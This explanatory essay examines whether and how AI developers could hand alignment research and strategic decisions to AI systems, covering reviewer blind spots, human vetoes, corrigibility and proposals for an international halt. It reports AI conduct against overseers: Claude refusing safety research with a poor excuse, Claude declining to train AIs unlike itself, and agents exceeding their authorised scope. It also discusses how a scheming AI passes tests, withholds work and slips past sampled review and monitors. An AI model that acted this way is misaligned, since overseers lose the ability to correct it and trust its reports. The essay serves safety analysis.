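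Bowkis and colleagues suggest a way to reduce how much people have to read. An agent would regularly produce a few new pieces of research that captured the findings of a large collection. Its score would depend on how well another agent could predict the collection's conclusions from those pieces alone. This might let people keep up, but an agent that accurately condensed mistaken research would also score well.

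### The errors that reviewers let through

Human judgement is systematically wrong on the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues most, so more time wouldn't help. People do some other vague tasks reliably, such as recognising a bus in a picture, even though they can't say exactly what makes it a bus. They are much less reliable at deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a larger one.

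Whole fields can be wrong for a long time. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 eventually led them to abandon it. Physicists had time to correct the mistake because nobody was about to deploy anything that depended on it.

Training on human approval could also hide how many errors remain. Suppose a thousand AI-written papers contain 100 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They find 92 errors and miss 28. Training then eliminates 90 of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones. In the next thousand papers, reviewers find 11 errors and miss 19.

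Reviewers now see 88% fewer errors in the papers, but the number they miss has fallen by only about a third, so the papers have improved far less than reviewers believe. If the AI now writes ten thousand papers instead of one thousand, reviewers would miss 190 errors.

People may also not think to look for some kinds of error. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that builds a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model under test could see the name and behave well. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not check for it. Later, the AI's arguments may rely on concepts that people can't follow at all.

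AI help with reviewing may not solve this. Debate and similar methods give people smaller questions, but some of these are still hard to judge, such as how much one experiment reveals about the next model. Someone must then combine the answers, which requires knowing which of them could be wrong for the same reason. Carlsmith similarly thinks a giant team of average crowdworkers would struggle to judge new work in string theory, even if AIs split up the questions and debated them.

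Bowkis and colleagues propose testing such methods on questions that experts can answer and non-experts can't. If the methods bring non-experts close to the experts' answers, they may also help experts judge an AI that knows more than they do.

This argument is also a reason to prefer trust evaluations that don't depend on a grader's opinion, such as checking an AI's forecasts against what happens, where being persuasive doesn't help. An AI may score well on a work trial or a conceptual exam because it shares the graders' blind spots, and a safety case that relied on such results would have the same weakness.

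### If the AI might be scheming

Greenblatt's behavioural tests depend on his assumption that the developer has ruled out scheming by other means. He also assumes that nobody has tampered with the training data or can hijack the AI later, and that the AI doesn't change its behaviour when it notices it is being tested. Clymer's trust condition needs similar assumptions.

Without them, passing a test could even be slightly bad news. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI is scheming. An honest AI has an 80% chance of passing because it sometimes makes mistakes, while a schemer always passes because it works out what the testers want to see. After a pass, the chance that the AI is scheming is

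0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.24.

The test has removed some clumsy honest AIs and no schemers.

Tests of ability remain more informative than other tests when an AI may be trying to deceive its evaluators. An AI can't fake the solution to a hard problem, so if it rediscovers a withheld research finding that it couldn't have remembered or guessed, it has the skill being tested. Failure is harder to interpret, because a deceptive AI might hide what it can do.

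While the developer is unsure whether the AI is scheming, Greenblatt would keep improving the tests alongside work on scheming, because the AI may turn out to be honest, and methods that improve its skills may carry over even if it isn't. If the AI is clearly scheming, he would move effort from the tests to eliminating the scheming and perhaps to stronger controls.

Researchers could also look for deception in the AI's internal workings. But they would first have to show that their tools work on models whose motives they already know, and then have some reason to think the tools also work on the AI being tested. Carlsmith says that extrapolating from easier to harder problems also fails for a scheming AI, since it can behave well at every level people can check.

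Carlsmith thinks a developer might still get useful research from an AI that could be scheming, though he finds the idea frightening and would want it to be temporary. People would need to check each result well enough to catch deliberate sabotage, get the AI to stop withholding its best work, and prevent it from escaping or manipulating them. He is more hopeful about this for experiments than for conceptual research, because experiments are easier to check. The AI would do the research, but people would still have to decide whether to accept each result.

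## Which decisions stay with people after a handoff, and could they still make them?

As long as people check an AI's results, they can refuse any of them. Under full deference they give up that check, along with most decisions about research, risk and strategy. Even then, Greenblatt's Redwood Research post leaves people to decide long-run questions that depend mainly on values. His examples are how Earth should be governed and what should happen to the "cosmic endowment", meaning the resources in all the space civilisation could ever reach.

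Slow decision-makers can handle questions such as who may settle another galaxy, because nobody has to answer them this century. People could spend decades on such a question, hold elections and change their minds, as long as nothing that happens in the meantime takes the choice away. AIs would have a large advantage in urgent decisions, such as how to respond to a competitor that will deploy a dangerous AI in three weeks.

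Keeping the choice open is difficult because the AIs would themselves decide when to build more capable successors, which policies to urge on governments, and whether to cooperate with foreign competitors or sabotage them. Greenblatt expects the AIs would roughly have to stay ahead of rivals in industry and military power as well as in AI.

Suppose the AIs deter a hostile government by building automated factories and a robot army for the United States. The plan works and nobody dies. Twenty years later, delegates from every country meet to decide how Earth should be governed, and no other country's army can match the American one. The delegates still have the right to decide, but the AIs' strategy has already determined much of the outcome.

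Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap lists ways to end the danger that would leave different people in power. If the AIs publish a cheap alignment method, many companies and countries could end up with powerful AIs. If the AIs secure a law that bars everyone else from building AI, only one company ends up with them. A developer could require human approval for any step that would be hard to reverse, but this would put people back in charge of part of the strategy and slow it down.

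### Orders through an official channel

The authority people keep is useful only if the AIs still obey them. Greenblatt wants the AIs to stay corrigible to a group of people, or to a structure that people ultimately run, such as part of the US government. The group would give its orders through an official channel, so that an AI would not have to obey someone who stole an employee's password.

The channel needs rules for cases where it is unclear who has authority. Suppose a committee of seven controls it and votes four to three to change how the AIs must behave, but one of the four resigned that morning and her letter hasn't reached the chair. Without a rule for whether her vote counts, the AIs would be deciding who is in charge whether they obeyed the vote or ignored it.

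Greenblatt expects each generation of AIs to clarify such edge cases of corrigibility reasonably and pass the result on. It would be safer for people to settle as many as they can beforehand, as constitutions do for presidential succession, because an AI that interprets the rules governing its own obedience has some control over them.

The committee must also know when to step in. Even if the AIs answer every question truthfully, the committee can't ask about a plan it has never heard of. The developer would therefore need to list what the AIs must report without being asked, such as a plan to train a successor or interfere with a competitor.

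### Who gives the orders

Greenblatt leaves open which people should hold this power. A company's directors answer mainly to its owners, and a US agency answers to one country's government, but how Earth should be governed concerns everyone. In *The Checklist*, Bowman proposed passing the largest decisions to institutions with democratic legitimacy, some of which may not exist yet.

Which decisions stay with people matters more if the AIs are very obedient. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, an August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt points out that a president who wants to do something villainous now needs people to carry it out. Some of them would refuse, stall or alert the press, even if the order was legal. A government staffed by AIs that obey every order would lose this protection. Greenblatt doubts that ethical guardrails would solve the problem, because powerful governments could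 override them while ordinary users would still be restricted by them.

The alternative is to give AIs values of their own. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, goes some way toward this. The company wants Claude to be good as well as helpful, and to put society's interests first when they conflict with a user's. Greenblatt thinks this is the worse choice overall. People disagree about what words such as "virtue" mean, and outsiders can't see the training data that shapes what Claude takes them to mean. An AI with long-run aims may also have a reason to seek power to achieve them.

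Values of this kind also make it harder to tell whether an AI is refusing on principle or malfunctioning. Greenblatt told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had heard of Claude refusing to help with safety research it seemed to dislike and giving a poor excuse. In one evaluation, Claude often refused to train another AI to have different properties from its own.

An AI's refusal to retrain itself matters little if a person can do the training instead. Greenblatt imagines a case where AIs do nearly all the work at Anthropic and people no longer follow what is happening. The company notices a bad trait in Claude and asks it to retrain itself, and Claude declines. Anthropic still has the right to order the retraining but may have nobody who can do it.

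Dividing command of the AIs among several institutions is probably a better protection against a bad ruler than giving the AIs aims of their own. For example, an order to change the AIs' values might need the agreement of a court and a legislature, while either one alone could order the AIs to stop. This would leave some disputes unresolved for months, which is tolerable for long-run questions but not for an attack already under way.

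### Five thousand workdays a day

Even people with a clear right to decide may not have time to use it. Clymer imagines a company whose AI agents perform 10,000 four-hour research tasks every 24 hours. A human researcher still has to press "approve" before each deployment, but she can't keep up and wouldn't know if the agents were faking safety results.

The agents do 40,000 hours of work a day, or 5,000 eight-hour workdays. The number of full-time reviewers that the company needs is

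5,000 · f / r,

where f is the share of the work they check and r is how many times faster they can check a task than do it. To check 1% of the tasks by redoing them, the company needs 50 people. If checking is ten times faster than doing, it needs five people for the same 1%, or 500 to check everything. For research that is as slow to check as to produce, checking everything takes 5,000.

A large AI company could afford fifty reviewers, so the question is what a 1% sample would catch. Suppose agents sabotage ten of the 10,000 tasks every day, and reviewers recognise sabotage whenever they see it. A random sample has about a 10% chance of including at least one of the ten on a given day. Over 30 days the chance rises to

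1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Checking a 1% sample of tasks protects quite well against a frequent fault, although the agents will have sabotaged 300 tasks by the time the sample is likely to catch one. If an agent sabotages a single task, perhaps the test that decides whether a successor is safe, the sample has only a 1% chance of including it.

Clymer would therefore use automated monitors to point human reviewers to the most suspicious work. If a monitor shows reviewers half of all sabotaged tasks, the chance of catching the single task rises from 1% to 50%. This improvement depends on the monitor not sharing the agents' faults, since a monitor built from the same model might overlook the tasks that reviewers most need to see.

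### How a briefing can settle a vote

Reviewers might find every paper in a sample accurate and still reach the wrong decision. Suppose a board keeps the power to veto each new generation of AIs. Before seeing any evidence, the directors think there is a 20% chance the next model is scheming (odds of 0.25 to 1). The current AIs submit ten papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if the model is honest as if it is scheming.

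If the papers are independent, each one halves the odds, which become

0.25 × (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.00024.

That is about one chance in 4,000 that the model is scheming. But if all ten papers depend on the same uncertain assumption, together they may provide little more evidence than one paper. If they count as only one, the odds are 0.25 × 1/2 = 0.125, or one chance in nine.

The board would probably approve the model if the risk were one in 4,000 and reject it if the risk were one in nine. A director who read all ten papers might find nothing wrong with any of them, but the outcome depends on how much the papers overlap. The AI that wrote the briefing has already judged that, and it could have made an honest mistake.

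Bowkis and colleagues expect such overlaps to be hard to find, because groups of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them seem related. The overlap can also change suddenly. Suppose fifty papers assume that a model can't do "gradient hacking", which means influencing its own training to protect its goals. If the next model learns to do it, all fifty may become wrong at once, and a briefing that treated them as separate evidence would be far too confident.

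A large volume of work also pressures reviewers to read quickly. People might keep broad decisions, such as which lines of research deserve more resources, but Bowkis and colleagues list these among the tasks that people judge badly.

### Ways to make review easier

Clymer wants AIs to organise their research so that people can check any part of it separately. Each claim would state its assumptions, and each assumption would have its own evidence. Suppose a safety argument has four main claims, each resting on four others, and so on for four levels. The argument would contain 340 claims, but a director who doubts one could follow it down through four steps without reading the rest.

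This would help the fifty reviewers far more than a pile of papers would, but it would help less with an assumption that many branches share and none states. Bowkis and colleagues mention one possible remedy, a Bayesian belief network, which is a diagram that records how doubt about one claim should change confidence in others. In the example of the ten papers, it could show the board that all ten depend on the same assumption, but only if someone knew enough to draw that connection.

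Companies could also improve human review. Bowkis and colleagues suggest choosing and training reviewers carefully, and making agents point out the decisions a result depends on. They also suggest the Delphi method, in which experts give their judgements separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. This might stop one confident director from swaying the others, but it wouldn't help if they all had the same misleading briefing.

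Bowkis and colleagues think such measures are probably not enough, because human judgement has limits that a better procedure can't remove. They propose testing different combinations of people and agents on research problems that experts have already solved but that the agents couldn't have seen in training. A developer could then learn which combination leads non-experts to the right answer, and how often a human veto improves the result.

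The most dependable remedy is to have the agents do less work. If a company's 200 reviewers can redo 400 tasks a day and it wants a tenth of all tasks redone, its agents can do only 4,000 tasks a day instead of 10,000, a loss of 60% of their output. The company could probably bear this for a while if it had a comfortable lead, but a close competitor would put it under strong pressure to cut the reviewing instead.

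### Handing over by drift

Greenblatt and Larsen expect most companies to give in to this pressure without admitting it. They guess that companies will increase capabilities too quickly but delay an official handoff to keep people involved. People would then become too slow to follow what the AIs are doing, and the AIs would be in charge in practice.

In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt suggests that a company may keep building more powerful AIs while avoiding a handoff because handing over to AI sounds more frightening. He would welcome a slowdown that gave people more time to prepare for a handoff, but he objects to companies putting off that preparation while their AIs keep getting more capable.

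Suppose a company's safety committee meets every Friday to approve the week's experiments. In January it reads every proposal, by June it reads only summaries, and by December it approves a list of 70,000 tasks in an hour. No one proposed a handoff, so no one tested whether the AIs were ready for one. The company also never decided which questions to reserve for people, who could give the AIs orders, or how to take authority back.

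Greenblatt and Larsen would rather track when AIs are becoming capable enough to take over, and then put them in charge on purpose if the alternatives are worse. A deliberate handoff gives directors, employees and governments a specific proposal to reject, and gives the company a reason to write down the terms while it can still enforce them.

A company could fairly argue that transferring authority gradually is safer because it can notice a problem early and take back one task at a time. But the committee in the example couldn't take a task back in December if nobody still knew how to do it. To preserve this option, a company would have to keep some people in practice, much as airlines have pilots practise flying by hand.

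Written limits alone are also not enough. Agents exceeded their authorised scope several times in 2026, and OpenAI shelved a model that did so in tests.

### The case for giving AI the long-run questions too

Greenblatt lets the AIs decide strategy but keeps the largest questions of value for people. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the utilitarian blogger Bentham's Bulldog would eventually let AIs decide most of those questions too. He wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. He argues that AIs could become wiser, kinder and much faster than people, and that they should reach moral conclusions by careful reflection instead of preserving 21st-century values.

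His best argument is that moral mistakes would matter more in a very large future. Suppose people could fill a region of space with either 100 billion lives at a welfare level of 1, barely worth living, or 1 billion lives at a level of 50. Totalism adds up all the welfare, so the first option scores 100 billion and the second 50 billion. A critical-level theory subtracts a threshold from each life's welfare before adding. If the threshold is 5, the first option scores minus 400 billion and the second 45 billion. The option totalism prefers is therefore a catastrophe under the critical-level theory, and philosophers don't agree on which theory is right.

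Bentham's Bulldog doubts that people would work this out for themselves, or act on the answer if an AI told them. He notes that almost every past society did things that now seem monstrous, and would find it suspicious if ours were the first exception. Most future minds may be digital, and people might mistreat them on a huge scale. If no moral theory is objectively right, he would have AIs look for a compromise between the views people would hold after careful thought.

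He doesn't want the handoff to happen soon. The AIs would first need to show that they aren't scheming, have stable preferences, and can do philosophy better than the best human philosophers. They would also have to be far more intelligent than people and succeed at less important work, such as running a company. For a period, people would make the major decisions with AI advice. If the handoff came early, he would want a legal process through which people could take power back.

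One route he favours is to give digital minds political rights. They could become so numerous that they would eventually make nearly all decisions, even if democracy remained in place. The weakness is that whoever can copy an AI can create voters. A company might add a million the week before an election, so governments would have to decide who may make copies before deciding whether the copies may vote.

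### Is a human veto worth having?

Bentham's Bulldog also considers leaving people in charge, with AIs as advisers. He compares this to letting a beginner veto chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves, which would only make Carlsen play worse. He adds that people would use the veto in the wrong places, because they correct the moral errors they don't mind correcting and are left with the ones they most want to keep.

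The chess comparison depends on everyone already knowing who the better player is. Carlsen has a public record of wins, but there is no comparable way to check whether an AI has answered a moral question correctly. When a wise AI recommends something that most people find repugnant, they may be wrong to refuse. But a subtly misaligned AI would also make repugnant recommendations, with equally good arguments, and people would have trouble telling which kind of AI they were dealing with.

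A veto can also be worth having when the person who holds it has worse judgement than the AI. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 major proposals, of which 990 are good and ten are disastrous. People reject a tenth of the good ones and half of the disastrous ones. They lose 99 good proposals and prevent five disasters, so the veto is worth keeping if the harm from one disaster outweighs the benefit of about twenty good proposals. That seems likely for decisions that can't be undone.

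As another protection, Bentham's Bulldog suggests acting only when leading AIs from several companies agree. This would make it harder for one company to use its AI to seize power. The agreement would do less to show that the AIs are right, since they may have learned from much the same data and may share the same errors.

He also argues that leaving power with people isn't obviously less risky than giving it to AIs that might later give it back. People have locked in terrible institutions too. But people who keep power could still hand it over later, whereas a much more capable AI could prevent them from taking it back. Greenblatt's example of an AI that declines to retrain itself is a reason to take that difference seriously.

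Bentham's Bulldog and Greenblatt disagree most about who should decide what happens in space. Bentham's Bulldog proposes a compromise in which people keep the solar system and a large share of resources, while AIs decide what to do with the rest of the universe. Most people may care little about distant galaxies, but if nearly all future lives will be there, the compromise gives AIs nearly all of what Greenblatt would reserve for people.

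### The case for stopping first

Some researchers at MIRI think developers shouldn't work towards a handoff at all. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt on developing more capable AI, possibly for decades. They call relying on automated alignment research "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes", though they accept that it might work if developers had a detailed plan and were far more cautious than they are now.

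Scher and colleagues see a dilemma in choosing which AIs should do the research. The first AIs as capable as people may be unable to work out how to align superintelligence quickly. More capable AIs would have a better chance, but building them adds to the danger the research is supposed to remove. The first AIs must also either be aligned already or do useful work despite being misaligned. Scher and colleagues consider each unlikely, and doubt that anyone could be justifiably confident of either.

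Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that it takes time to notice a safety problem and more time to solve it, so a project that is racing will solve only the easiest ones. They add that if an AI is good at pretending to be aligned, its developers may not know they have a problem. This is a strong argument against a company's plan to finish alignment in a six-month pause, because the company would have to guess in advance that six months was enough.

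The proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those above 10²². Training some well-known models of 2025 took several times the higher figure. Inspectors would locate AI chips, and anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need

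10²⁴ / 3⁵ ≈ 4 × 10²¹

in five years, which is too few for the monitors to notice. Without limits on research, inspectors would eventually have to watch ordinary home computers.

People could keep using existing AI systems during the halt, presumably including agents like those that worked on alignment in the 2026 experiments. Governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of solving such problems over many years and broadly agreed on which methods work. Governments would then have to judge work that is hard to check, as a company planning a handoff would, but they would have far more time.

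The main objection is that governments may never agree to a halt. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist yet and suggest building up to the full agreement in stages. Barnett and Scher list political and technical feasibility among the assumptions that critics may dispute. A halt would also delay the benefits of AI and might fail if a country hid a project. It would leave a great deal of power with a few people, since the agreement's executive council would start with only the United States and China.

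Waiting also makes a halt harder. Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before AI can do much of the work of improving AI. After that, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index suggests that AI has already begun doing the work of improving AI.

Greenblatt shares much of the worry of MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher, and he also wants more time. If governments refuse to provide it, he would still go ahead with the handoff, while Barnett and Scher would put the effort into making a halt possible.

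Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch" (the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI projects worldwide), even if they haven't decided to use it. This could also help people who favour a handoff, because a committee that can shut down the data centres has a way to enforce its decision if an AI disobeys an order to stop. People would have to build and test the switch before the handoff, because afterwards they might need the AIs to tell them whether it still worked.
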